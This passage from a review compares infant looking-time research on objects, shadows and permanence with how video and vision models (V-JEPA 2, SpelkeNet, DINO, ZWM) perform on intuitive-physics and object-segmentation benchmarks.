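Infants also explore more after a violation. Perez and Feigenson (2022) ask in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* whether surprise only makes infants more active, and conclude that the infants are looking for an explanation. Margoni and colleagues add that an explanation can remove the surprise. Six-month-olds who had seen that a box was inert looked longer when it vanished from behind a screen, but those who had seen it move by itself did not. A feature-based learner could also acquire this difference, but it would need many separate rules about screens, motion and disappearance, whereas an infant that represents objects could use one.

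### When a model's error follows the motion

Two studies from November 2026 raise the same problem for video models. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) distinguishes the information a model contains from what increases its prediction error.

They first used IntPhys 2 to train probes on frozen models, and tested the probes on scenes not used in training. One task was to tell possible events from impossible ones. The other was to identify which of four versions of a clip the model had received: the original, one with shifted colours, a darkened one, or one with selected parts recoloured. The VideoMAE2 model learns by filling in missing pixels. The last row uses only simple measurements of colour and change between frames.

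| Source of information | Possible or impossible (%) | Appearance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.9 | 97.7 |
| VideoMAE2 | 49.2 | 95.3 |
| Simple pixel measurements | 50.0 | 79.1 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the first task and 25 per cent on the second. A simple probe can therefore find some information in V-JEPA 2 about whether events are possible, but not much. On the original clips alone, the model's score fell to 54.8 per cent, which is not clearly better than the 51.8 per cent from pixel measurements. Shifting every colour in a clip makes a much larger visible change than most impossible events do, so the gap between the two tasks does not measure how much information the model contains about each.

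Hristov and colleagues then tested prediction error directly. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a platform with a gap in it. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, and these two movements were the same in both settings. Stopping is possible only on the solid platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap. V-JEPA 2 saw the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the embeddings of the rest.

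| Setting | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Event with the higher average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | Stopping, which is possible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible | Stopping, which is impossible |

Across 256 variations in the ball's size and position, the camera and the colours, the model's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept moving, whether or not anything was there to stop it. A researcher who tested only the gap would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 predicts that unsupported objects will fall. Comparing the model with an untrained network, as Garrido and colleagues do, might not reveal this mistake, because a model could learn from ordinary video that moving things tend to keep moving.

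The researchers also chose a cut-off on separate scenes and counted any event above it as impossible. This method classified 80.7 per cent of events correctly over the gap but 27.1 per cent on the solid platform, an average of 53.9 per cent. It wrongly classified about 69 per cent of possible events as impossible, including every ball that landed normally.

Other controls altered the video without adding a physical violation. In 192 videos of colliding and falling objects, replacing a stretch of video with one repeated frame usually raised the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, while shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it. The model's encoder had access to the frames the model was supposed to predict in this test, so the result may not carry over to true forecasting. Three other models, which predict the effects of an action, had higher errors when given the wrong action, so they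 use the action. But changing the colours also raised their errors.

These results show that V-JEPA 2's prediction error can be a poor guide to what is physically possible. The model may still have some knowledge of solidity, because the platform test covers one simple kind of artificial scene, and a sudden stop may be hard to predict even for a model that represents the ball and the platform.

### Surprise in the right place

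Xu and Cai compare each model's global score, taken over the whole picture, with a local score for the patches where the violation is visible. They mark these patches from the first frame in which the relevant object differs between the two videos.

They tested four V-JEPA models, one trained on BabyView, one on SAYCam and two on much larger collections of video. The test videos came from IntPhys 1, an earlier set of possible and impossible events, and Physical Concepts, the set made for PLATO. On continuity in Physical Concepts, the SAYCam model scored about 80 per cent when they averaged over the whole picture but only 54 per cent in the marked patches, so most of its apparent success came from outside those patches. One of the two models trained on more video improved from about 68 per cent over the whole picture to 73 per cent in the marked patches, so its response at least came from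 the relevant part of the picture.

For an early version of the BabyView model, Xu and Cai compared the two scores on each of 150 pairs from Physical Concepts. Both scores were right on 47 pairs and wrong on 60. Only the local score was right on 24, and only the global score on 19, so they disagreed on 28.7 per cent of pairs. We can infer little about capable models from this figure, because the local score was right on 47 per cent of pairs and the global score on 44 per cent, both below chance. By the end of training the two scores agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs, but accuracy was still close to 50 per cent.

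Even when a response occurs in the relevant part of a scene, it can have the wrong cause. In one IntPhys 1 example, three of the models had a higher error in the marked patches for the possible event than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest this may be because the object moved only in the possible video. Infant researchers face a similar problem with total looking time, and eye-tracking has sometimes revealed responses to a particular part of a scene that were not apparent from the total.

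### What a test must include

To answer the sceptic, a test has to vary what is physically possible independently of how things look and move. The platform experiment does this for motion, because each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. The drawbridge experiment does it only for the full swing, which becomes possible when the box is moved aside. No condition makes the short swing impossible. An infant version of the platform test would answer the sceptic only if infants looked longer at the stop over the gap and at the fall through the solid platform. It would also have to use the same infants or matched groups in both settings.

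The test should also include colour changes that do not affect the physics, and ordinary events that are hard to predict, to find out how often these produce the same response. Researchers should record where and when the response occurs, using eye-tracking for infants and patch-by-patch error for models. They also need a second measure that does not depend on surprise, such as infants' searching or a model's prediction of what will happen if someone pushes the object.

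Even a viewer who passed all these tests might be relying on features that usually go with solid bodies. To rule that out, a test must use objects that can be told apart only by their histories. Suppose a child watches someone put a sweet under one of two identical cups, and the cups then change places in full view. The cups look the same and the sweet is no longer where it was hidden, so the child can find it only by following the right cup.

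## Whether units are formed by shared motion and touch or by appearance

Appearance and movement suggest different divisions in each of three ordinary scenes: a red block standing against a blue one, two identical cups side by side, and a bottle with a printed logo.

| Scene | Spelke's principles | Virtual poke | Similar appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue blocks, touching and still | One unit until a block moves | Two units, if the model has learned that blocks come apart | Two units |
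| Two identical cups with a gap between them | Two units | Two units | One unit |
| Logo on a bottle | One unit | One unit | Two units |

Spelke's principles and the poke test both concern motion, but they divide the blocks differently. Spelke's principles apply to movement the viewer has seen, whereas the poke test concerns movement that has not happened. Given a still picture, the model must use appearance as evidence of how things would move, so it must have learned that a join like the one between the blocks usually separates two objects. On the rival view, patches form a unit because they look alike, regardless of how they would move if pushed. The cups and the logo distinguish these views better than the blocks do, because in those cases a good predictor of motion should group patches by how they would move, even when resemblance suggests a different grouping.

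### Outlining what would move

Most collections of outlined photographs cannot settle whether units are formed by shared motion and touch or by appearance, because their annotators outlined named categories, often including sky and grass. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore assembled SpelkeBench, a set of 500 images in which every outlined region should be a Spelke segment. They started from EntitySeg, a collection of detailed, outlined internet photographs. They first removed everything labelled as "stuff", such as sky, ground and terrain. Then they went through the remaining categories by eye and removed things that ordinarily stay put, such as kitchen sinks, traffic signs and large fixtures. Finally, they picked varied scenes in which only suitable regions were left. They also outlined objects by hand in about 50 images from robot recordings.

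Nobody pushed the objects in these photographs, so the outlines show what people think would move together. What would move depends partly on who is pushing, since a plumber can move a sink that a child can't.

In the first test, a model receives one point on each object, usually its centre, and has to outline the whole object. Recall is the share of true objects the model finds, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. SAM2 is a newer version of SAM, which learned from marked outlines, and Counterfactual World Modeling is the older method that copies a patch.

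| Model | Mean IoU | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| SAM2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| DINO, first version | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| DINOv2-G (larger) | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Counterfactual World Modeling | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The typical errors are what the examples of the cups and the logo would suggest. DINO merges neighbouring objects of the same category because its training gives them similar embeddings. SAM2 segments logos, shadows, camera lenses and areas of bare skin as separate objects. But its prompt can be ambiguous, since the centre of a bottle often lies on its label and a single point doesn't show which of the two the tester wants.

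However, predicting motion was not enough for a good score. The older patch-copying method also predicts motion, but its mean IoU was slightly below the first DINO's and 0.20 below SpelkeNet's. SAM2's was only 0.06 below SpelkeNet's.

In the second test the models get no points and must find every object themselves. The scoring program pairs each true object with at most one of the model's regions. Precision is the share of the model's regions that match a true object, and F1 combines precision with recall and is low when either is low. CutLER and ProMerge find objects by grouping the features of self-supervised image networks. Venkatesh and colleagues scored only the regions these two methods extract directly, not the output of the networks later trained on those regions.

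| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| CutLER | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| ProMerge | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| SpelkeNet | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

SAM2 usually produces a region close to the right one, but it also produces many others, of which only about one in nine matches a true region. These extra regions lower its F1 but not its mean IoU. Some of the drop in F1 comes from how the benchmark was filtered. The floor was removed from the true regions, so even a perfect outline of it counts as a mistake. SpelkeNet's F1 is only 0.02 higher than ProMerge's, which is weak evidence for motion over appearance when the models aren't given a point marking the object.

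An image-editing test depends less on the annotators' idea of an object. It uses 100 real scenes, each shown before and after an object is moved or turned. An editing program moves a region identified by SpelkeNet or SAM, and the score is the overlap between the object's location in the edited picture and its location in the real "after" picture. With one editing program, the overlap was 0.78 for SpelkeNet's regions and 0.63 for SAM's. That program shares its design with SpelkeNet, but SpelkeNet's regions also did better with three unrelated programs.

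Aw and colleagues compared ZWM with DINOv3 on a 547-image version of SpelkeBench. DINOv3 divides an image 256 pixels wide into a quarter as many patches as ZWM does, so they also tested it on images 512 pixels wide, where it uses as many patches as ZWM does at 256.

| Model | Training material | Mean IoU, 256 pixels | Mean IoU, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM | Children's video | 0.50 | – |
| ZWM | About 7,000 hours of varied video | 0.61 | – |
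| DINOv3 | Children's video | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| DINOv3 | Its usual images | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SAM2 | Marked outlines | 0.62 | – |

With the wider image, DINOv3 did slightly better than ZWM on children's video, although it then had four times as many pixels. ZWM did much better when it learned from varied video, and came close to SAM2 without training on any object outlines.

The procedure also helped DINOv3 by keeping only the patches that resembled the chosen point and were connected to it. This rule separates two identical cups with a gap between them, however similar their embeddings are. DINOv3's score therefore reflects both appearance and connectedness, and connectedness is half of Spelke's principle of cohesion.

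### What an appearance model contains

DINO's habit of merging similar objects might come from the way researchers read its output and not from a lack of information. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. It takes the patches' embeddings, x and y, and computes

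p(x, y) = σ(xᵀWy + b).

The probe multiplies the numbers in one embedding by the numbers in the other, weights each product using the learned weights W, and adds up the results plus a constant b. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

On DINOv2-L, the probe correctly judged whether two patches belonged to the same object for 90.2 per cent of pairs. Always answering "different" would score 72.6 per cent, because most pairs come from different objects, so the probe removes about two thirds of the errors left by that strategy. Another probe, which predicted the category of each patch and then compared the predictions, did worse, so the embeddings must hold something finer than category. In one photograph, the better probe distinguished overlapping deer.

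The training task makes a large difference. The same probe reached 84.2 per cent on a network trained to classify images, 82.9 on CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and 76.3 on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images. So filling in missing parts of still images seems to be a poor way to learn this information.

The probe learned from outlines that people drew, so DINOv2 might contain this information without using it. Li and colleagues found that removing the information from the network's internal activity lowered performance on other tasks, which is some evidence that the network does use it.

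A year later, Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, argued that the single accuracy figure conceals a weakness. Two patches picked at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal trained similar probes and measured how the probability they gave to a same-object pair changed with the distance d between the patches:

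P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c.

Here a is the size of the part that fades, λ sets how quickly it fades, and c is the part that stays the same at every distance. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The fitted c was about 0.43 and λ about 5.5 patches, so the fading part shrinks to 37 per cent of its size with every 5.5 patches. The numbers vary with the probe, but the probability fell with distance for all three types that Singal tried.

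Accuracy on same-object pairs is lowest for large objects, because they contain more distant pairs. On another set of photographs, it fell from 97.5 per cent for objects of two to four patches to 61.6 per cent for those of 64 or more. The probes also separated two objects of the same class, which tend to look alike, 12 to 13 percentage points less often than two objects of different classes. The gap persisted when Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size.

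Both are real failures if objects are defined by what moves together, because the back of a bus moves with its front and neighbouring cups move separately. In a third finding, the probe groups a mug's handle with the mug as readily as it groups two patches of the mug's body. This grouping is correct by the same standard, since the handle moves with the mug, but it confuses a part with its whole if the handle should count as a separate item.

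### People's judgments about photographs

*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models with adults. Each of 72 students looked at a dot in the middle of a photograph while a second dot flickered nearer or farther away, then pressed a button to report whether both dots were on the same object. There were 1,020 different trials, made from 255 photographs with four positions each for the second dot. In every photograph, another object overlapped the central one, and the distances between the dots were matched so that distance alone could not reveal the answer.

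Adults were right 90 per cent of the time. They answered faster when both dots were on the same object, especially when the dots were close together. Distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. They answered more slowly when the dots lay on parts with different textures, or when the scene held several objects of the same category. Some of the cases that are hard for DINO are therefore also hard for adults, though adults mostly get them right.

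Adeli and colleagues trained a small add-on program to answer the same question from nine networks' embeddings at the two dots. It was right on 91.9 per cent of trials with DINOv3 and 89.0 per cent with DINOv2, compared with between 60.0 and 72.2 per cent for four networks trained on category labels. MAE reached 80.7 per cent, ahead of the first DINO at 76.5, but it did poorly in Li and colleagues' test, which used different photographs and a different way of reading the embeddings.

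A program can give the same answers as people without the same cases being difficult for it, so Adeli and colleagues also trained the add-ons to predict how long people took. DINOv3's predictions were again the closest, but one half of the participants predicted the other half's times better. The better a network's similar patches lined up with objects, the better it predicted reaction times, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine networks. When the researchers retrained the four label-trained networks to copy DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches, accuracy rose by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points and the reaction-time predictions also improved.

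This is good evidence that resemblance between patches tracks how adults group things in photographs. It is weaker evidence about what adults count as a unit, because the correct answers came from COCO's category outlines and a tone sounded whenever participants disagreed with them. The photographs also contained no motion. Adults may rely on appearance because they have spent years watching things move and appearance predicts movement. Three-month-old infants have had little of that experience.

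### When only motion defines the object

A camouflaged animal is visible only when it moves. A film of moving dots can reproduce this effect by removing appearance altogether, so that no single frame contains an outline. Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024), in *Object segmentation from common fate*, made realistic videos of one object moving in front of a moving background. They then replaced each video with 500 dots that moved exactly as the scene had. Each dot lasted eight frames.

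They tested 40 optical-flow models and one much older model from neuroscience. For each model, they trained a network on ordinary video to find the object from the model's motion estimates, then tested the network on the dots without further training.

| Source of motion estimates | IoU, ordinary video | IoU, moving dots |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-energy model (1998) | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GMFlow, best flow model on dots | 0.89 | 0.38 |
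| RAFT, its best version on dots | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| FlowFormer++, best on ordinary video | 0.91 | 0.09 |

When Tangemann and colleagues asked people to identify shapes in moving dots, every leading optical-flow model did worse than the people, and only a motion-energy model matched them. Optical-flow networks match features between two frames, and those features evidently depend on the textures of ordinary scenes. The motion-energy model treats a video as a block of frames stacked in time. Anything that moves leaves a slanted trace through the block, and filters tuned to different slants respond to its speed and direction, whatever it looks like.

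These flow models are not self-supervised video predictors, so the result does not show how ZWM or V-JEPA would perform. But it raises a doubt about SpelkeNet, whose training displacements came from SeaRAFT, a successor to RAFT. If SeaRAFT shares RAFT's weakness, SpelkeNet has learned about motion mostly where texture made it easy to measure. A high score on photographs cannot show whether this happened. In the rod experiments, four-month-olds joined a black rod to a speckled polygon because the two moved together, and SpelkeBench does not test whether models can do the same.

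### Contact, and what infants make of shadows

In 1973 William Ball tested one half of Spelke's contact principle, the rule against action at a distance. Infants repeatedly saw an object move behind a screen. Then a stationary second object, half hidden by the screen, began moving in the same direction. Adults who see this assume that the objects collided behind the screen. When Ball removed the screen, infants looked longer, compared with a baseline group, when the first object stopped short of the second than when the two collided, as though they too had assumed contact. *Infant Sensitivity to Shadow Motions* (Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke, 1998) describes the experiment and reports a successful replication with infants of three and six months. It also cites work by Laura Kotovsky in which infants of five and a half months responded in line with the other half of the principle, that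 objects affect each other when they touch.

The parts of an object touch and move together, but a shadow can do either without the other. It follows a ball it does not touch, and it stays behind when the box it falls on slides away. Because a shadow stands out by appearance alone, much like a logo, infants' responses to shadows show whether they rely on motion and touch or on appearance.

Van de Walle and colleagues hung a ball over a box with a dark disc on top that looked like the ball's shadow. A cardboard cut-out inside the lit box produced the disc, so the experimenters could move it freely. Adults found the display natural until the disc moved in a way no shadow would. Infants could see the disc too. In a preliminary experiment, all twelve infants looked longer when only the disc moved than when nothing moved.

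In the main experiment, 32 infants aged five and eight months first got used to the motionless scene. Half then saw the ball move while the shadow either followed it or stayed put. The other half saw the box move while the shadow either stayed under the ball or moved with the box. In both groups, infants tended to look longer when the shadow behaved as a real one would. This preference appeared in 25 of the 32 infants, although it was only marginally reliable in the box group alone. A preference for movement cannot explain the pattern, since one group looked longer at the moving shadow and the other at the still one. The infants seem to have expected the shadow to move with the surface it touched.

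The infants may have known how shadows behave but mistaken this one for a stain. To test this, the researchers habituated another 32 infants to a shadow behaving naturally in one respect and then tested them on the other. Infants who knew about shadows should have been surprised by unnatural movement, but they had no consistent preference, and 14 looked longer at the natural event. They had stopped expecting the patch to behave like part of an object, but they didn't expect it to behave like a shadow. They may also have taken it for a third object, free to move by itself.

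Infants may have looked longer at the natural events in the main experiment simply because they enjoyed seeing shadows behave as they do at home. The last experiment does not fully rule this out, because by then those infants had already watched a natural shadow for many trials. If the researchers' interpretation is right, infants treat a visible patch as part of whatever it touches, whereas SAM2 would segment it separately.

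### Pushing things in a model

The nearest equivalent for models is Aw and colleagues' hand-and-object test, which has 100 pairs of pictures showing a tabletop before and after a hand moves something. ZWM receives the first picture and a few patches of the second: a small one showing where the hand ended up, and some at the border showing that the camera has not moved. It must predict the rest of the second picture. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true outcome than to the starting picture. By this lenient measure, ZWM trained on children's video was right 95 per cent of the time.

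A stricter measure compares the predicted and true displacements and accepts a normalised error of up to 50 per cent. The table gives the share of predictions that passed, first for the handled object and then overall.

| What the model must predict | Handled object (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion: an object moves as a whole | 98 | 98 |
| Support: an object falls when its support goes | 84 | 81 |
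| Support: the top object moves with the bottom one | 83 | 83 |
| Force transfer: a pushed object moves another | 93 | 86 |
| Force separation: an object at a distance stays put | 99 | 99 |

Force transfer and force separation correspond to the two halves of the contact principle, so ZWM has learned much of it from watching. Separation is the easier half, since a model can pass by moving only what the hand holds. A sharper test would keep the two objects and the push the same and vary only whether the objects touch. Aw and colleagues also tested twelve scenes in which one object ran into another without a hand moving it. ZWM predicted that a heavy-looking object would push a light one along and that a light one would stop against a heavy one. The researchers judged these predictions by eye and ran each scene once, so the result is only suggestive.

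Van de Walle and colleagues' display might distinguish infants from a network that predicts pixels. Such a network reduces its error by predicting that a shadow will move with the ball that casts it, because shadows do so in its training videos. It may therefore group the shadow with the ball, whereas infants grouped it with the box.

### Whether a stack is one unit

The idea of grouping things that move together is hardest to apply when one object rests on another, because SpelkeNet returns the whole stack when someone pokes the bottom item. With a cup on a saucer, an annotator who had outlined only the saucer would mark this as an error, but an annotator who had been asked what would move would accept it.

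The method for finding all the objects without chosen points has the same problem. It records how far each point moves under every poke. To score how strongly two points belong together, it multiplies the distances they move under each poke and adds the products. Suppose one poke moves the saucer by 10 pixels, carrying the cup, and another moves the cup alone by 10. Two points on the saucer score 10 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 100, and a point on the saucer and a point on the cup also score 10 × 10 + 0 × 10 = 100. Two points on the cup score 10 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 200. The method therefore can't separate the cup from the saucer when it starts from a point on the saucer, though it can when it starts from a point on the cup.

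Chen and colleagues' definition of a Spelke object depends on what could happen to the things in a scene, so a cup resting on a saucer counts as two objects unless someone has glued them together, even if the picture looks the same either way. Spelke's own principles treat the cup and saucer as one object for as long as they sit still, because the principles concern what a viewer who has seen no movement is entitled to assume.

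The stack seems better described as several units, at least for a viewer who knows about lifting. Moving any part of a rigid body moves the rest, as with a mug and its handle. In a stack, lifting the bottom object also lifts the top one, but lifting the top object leaves the bottom one behind. A model that pokes both the top and the bottom can detect this difference and use it to work out what rests on what, which a single outline around the stack would not show. But someone carrying the saucer across a room has to treat the stack as one load, and for that purpose SpelkeNet's output for a poke at the bottom is the useful one.

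## Whether a hidden object is still represented

Shared motion picks out an object only while the object is in view. To keep representing a cup after it goes behind a box, a viewer must retain information from when the cup was visible. Jean Piaget concluded from how infants search that they lack this ability for much of their first year. For example, a six-month-old reaching for a toy will usually stop if someone drops a cloth over it.

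Searching takes planning as well as memory, so Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman measured looking instead. Their 1985 study showed five-month-olds the rotating screen described earlier. The infants looked longer at the impossible full swing than at the short one, but not when the box sat beside the screen's path. They would have reason to find the full swing odd only if they expected both that the box still existed and that the screen couldn't pass through it.

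In *Origins of Knowledge* (1992), Spelke and three colleagues tested which expectations about hidden motion appear earliest in infancy. Four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen to the floor of a small stage. The experimenters then added a shelf above the floor, dropped the ball behind the screen again, and removed the screen to show the ball either on the shelf or on the floor. Infants looked longer when the ball was on the floor, although it had landed there every time before. Infants of two and a half months also looked longer when a ball rolled behind a screen and turned up on the far side of a wall.

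The same infants' expectations did not extend to gravity or inertia. In another experiment, the researchers removed the surface that had stopped the ball, and the ball then appeared either on the floor or in mid-air where the surface had been. A ball stopping in mid-air violates both principles, but the four-month-olds did not look longer at that outcome. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) summarizes infant research and reports that infants respond to such violations at about eight to ten months.

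### How IntPhys scores a model

Riochet and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into IntPhys, a test for video models. Its computer-generated videos cover three expectations: objects don't appear or vanish, they keep their shape, and they follow continuous paths. The videos come in sets of four. In a typical set, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops to reveal one or two. Two of the videos are possible (one object stays one, two stay two) and two are impossible (one becomes two, two become one). The possible pair and the impossible pair contain the same frames, joined differently, so a model can't use any single frame to tell whether a video is possible.

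A model passes a set of four videos if its total surprise is higher for the two impossible videos than for the two possible ones. Suppose its surprise, measured by prediction error, is 3 for the video with one object throughout, 6 for the video with two objects throughout, because two are harder to predict, and 5 for each impossible video. The impossible videos total 10 and the possible ones total 9, so the model passes, even though the possible two-object video has the highest error of the four. Riochet and colleagues therefore also compute a stricter score that compares videos across the whole test.

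Garrido and colleagues compared V-JEPA's error on pairs of possible and impossible videos. The error was higher for the impossible video in 98 per cent of IntPhys pairs. V-JEPA scored 66 per cent on GRASP, a larger artificial set, and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which consists of filmed events. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. The same was true of two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers asked which video was impossible. Those two models date from 2024, so their failure is poor evidence about current ones.

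The GRASP results show which expectations V-JEPA had learned. The table gives the accuracy of a smaller V-JEPA model trained on tutorial videos, for the five properties where it reliably beat untrained networks.

| Expectation | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Paths are continuous | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Objects need support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
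| Unsupported objects fall | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Moving objects keep moving | 62.0 | 54.3 |

V-JEPA showed no reliable gain for solidity, collisions or constant colour. Four-month-olds show nearly the reverse pattern, responding to violations of solidity but not of gravity. V-JEPA's results match what Spelke would predict for a learner that depended on experience, since falling is so common. The properties were measured with different tests, though, and some may just be harder to detect. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the low frame rate hides brief interactions between objects.

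The results support the case against built-in knowledge of object permanence and continuous paths, but not of solidity, which is half of Spelke's continuity principle.

### Reasons to doubt the high scores

Garrido and colleagues themselves question what the permanence score measures. V-JEPA tended to do best when it received only two frames and predicted the next fourteen. If a red ball is visible in those two frames, the model can predict that there will still be a red ball a little later. Keeping track of a ball that went out of sight before the prediction began is a different task, and they suggest it may be harder for the model.

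Scores also vary with the procedure. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used two frames of context for every GRASP test, and the original V-JEPA averaged 50.7 per cent, with 56.5 per cent on permanence. Garrido and colleagues had chosen the best context length for each property. But they found that using a fixed length lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly, so this choice may not explain the whole difference between the two papers' results.

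In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) report that the original IntPhys videos also contain a shortcut to the right answer, created by the way they were rendered. On a rebuilt version without this shortcut, the best models they tested, including V-JEPA 2, reached only about 71 per cent.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods when objects are out of sight. It also tests the expectation of solidity. Its videos come in sets of four, designed like the platform experiment described earlier. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or has a brick obstacle on it, and the ball either changes course or carries straight on.

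The table compares accuracy on the two tests. Cosmos is a video generator from Nvidia. The last column covers videos whose answers Meta keeps private.

| Viewer | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, private set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
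| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Cosmos also does well on the first test, so a model can succeed there without predicting embeddings as V-JEPA does. On the second test, every model scores close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The gap between people and models may be wider than the scores show, because people judged each video on its own while the video predictors could compare a matching pair, and the main-set figures are each model's best from several settings.

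Studies from 2026 found more information inside the models than their prediction errors reveal. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes trained on several video models correctly classified 55 to 68 per cent of IntPhys 2 videos. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compared kinds of probe. On the paper's measure, V-JEPA 2 scored 41.2 with the simplest kind and 78.4 with one that could relate different moments of a video. Shuffling the frames lowered the higher score by 23.5 points. But probes don't show what a model predicts about a hidden object.

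### Which of two worlds a prediction is nearer to

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined the prediction itself. V-JEPA 2 has two parts: an encoder, which turns the visible patches of a video into embeddings, and a predictor, which fills in the embeddings of the missing patches. Their method, which they call a belief probe, has four steps:

1. They render two versions of a scene in which a ball moves along a straight line. At a chosen frame the ball carries on in one version and vanishes in the other. The versions differ in nothing else.
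2. From that frame on, they remove the strip containing the ball's path from the encoder's input. What remains is the same for both versions.
3. The predictor fills in the missing strip.
4. They give the encoder each complete version and check which one the prediction is nearer to, at the place where the ball should be.

If the prediction is nearer to the version with the ball, the scene counts as "present". The researchers repeat this for 60 scenes and take a reading every 0.27 seconds, the length of V-JEPA 2's two-frame units. In a second form of the test, the ball stops shortly before it disappears.

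The table gives the share of scenes in which the ball was counted as present, for the middle-sized of three V-JEPA 2 models. The control scenes never contained a ball. "Copy" means reusing the embeddings from the last moment the ball was visible for every later moment.

| Condition | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
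| Moving ball, control | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball, copy | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Stationary ball, control | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Stationary ball, copy | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The share of scenes in which the method detects a moving ball falls from 0.92 to 0.00 in a single step. Even 0.92 overstates what the model has kept, because the method also detects a ball in 30 per cent of scenes that never had one. The model does better with a stationary ball, but after the first few readings it does worse than simple copying. A larger model does not solve the problem. For the largest of the three, the share for a moving ball falls from 0.98 to 0.17, and the model keeps a stationary ball in fewer scenes than the middle-sized one does.

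A sharp change in the share can come from a small change in the prediction. Xie and Alanwar also calculate

e = (distance to the world without the ball − distance to the world with it) / distance between the two worlds.

When e is positive, the prediction is nearer to the world with the ball. Its average fell from +0.014 to −0.030 as the share fell from 0.92 to 0.00. If the two worlds were 100 units apart, the prediction would start 1.4 units nearer to the world with the ball and end 3 units nearer to the world without it. In the control, it would be 9.4 units nearer to the world without the ball. The predictor therefore retains some trace of the ball, detectable for the whole test of about three and a half seconds, but the trace is too weak to bring the prediction clearly nearer to one world than the other.

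### Where the information goes

A simple probe that Xie and Alanwar trained on the encoder's embeddings detected the ball every time, even when its radius was only four pixels, so poor vision does not explain the loss. They also showed the model a box that closed over the ball and moved away. For the next 3.5 seconds, a probe using only the embeddings of the closed box correctly classified whether the ball was inside in 91 to 100 per cent of cases. However, the encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, including those from before the box closed. The result therefore shows that the information was available to the predictor, but not that the encoder can retain it from one clip to the next.

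The predictor made little use of information about the hidden ball. In matching scenes where the box opened again, the predictions for the inside of a moving box counted as "present" in 5 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds. For a stationary box, the figure was between 3 and 17 per cent. The encoder's probe, applied to the predictor's output for a moving box, found the ball in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none later. But a new probe trained on that output was at least 99 per cent accurate at distinguishing these scenes from ones where the box had never held a ball. The output evidently contains some information about what happened earlier, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball at that location.

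One possible explanation is that the predictor fills a gap from whatever surrounds it at the same moment. V-JEPA 2's training hides the same areas in every frame of a clip, so the visible surroundings are often a good guide. Two further tests fit this explanation. When the researchers showed the ball again in the last four frames, only the prediction for the moment just before its return changed, and only from 0.00 to 0.15. When they instead hid about 90 per cent of the rest of the picture, as in the model's training, the middle-sized model kept a moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. Xie and Alanwar treat the explanation as a hypothesis because they did not isolate the cause.

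The model showed a different weakness with videos of real hands, where the encoder itself lost most of the information about a hidden coin. The researchers added the coin to videos of an open palm that then closed. A probe on the encoder detected the coin with 75 to 89 per cent accuracy while the palm was open, but with only 56 to 59 per cent once it had closed.

### Other kinds of video model

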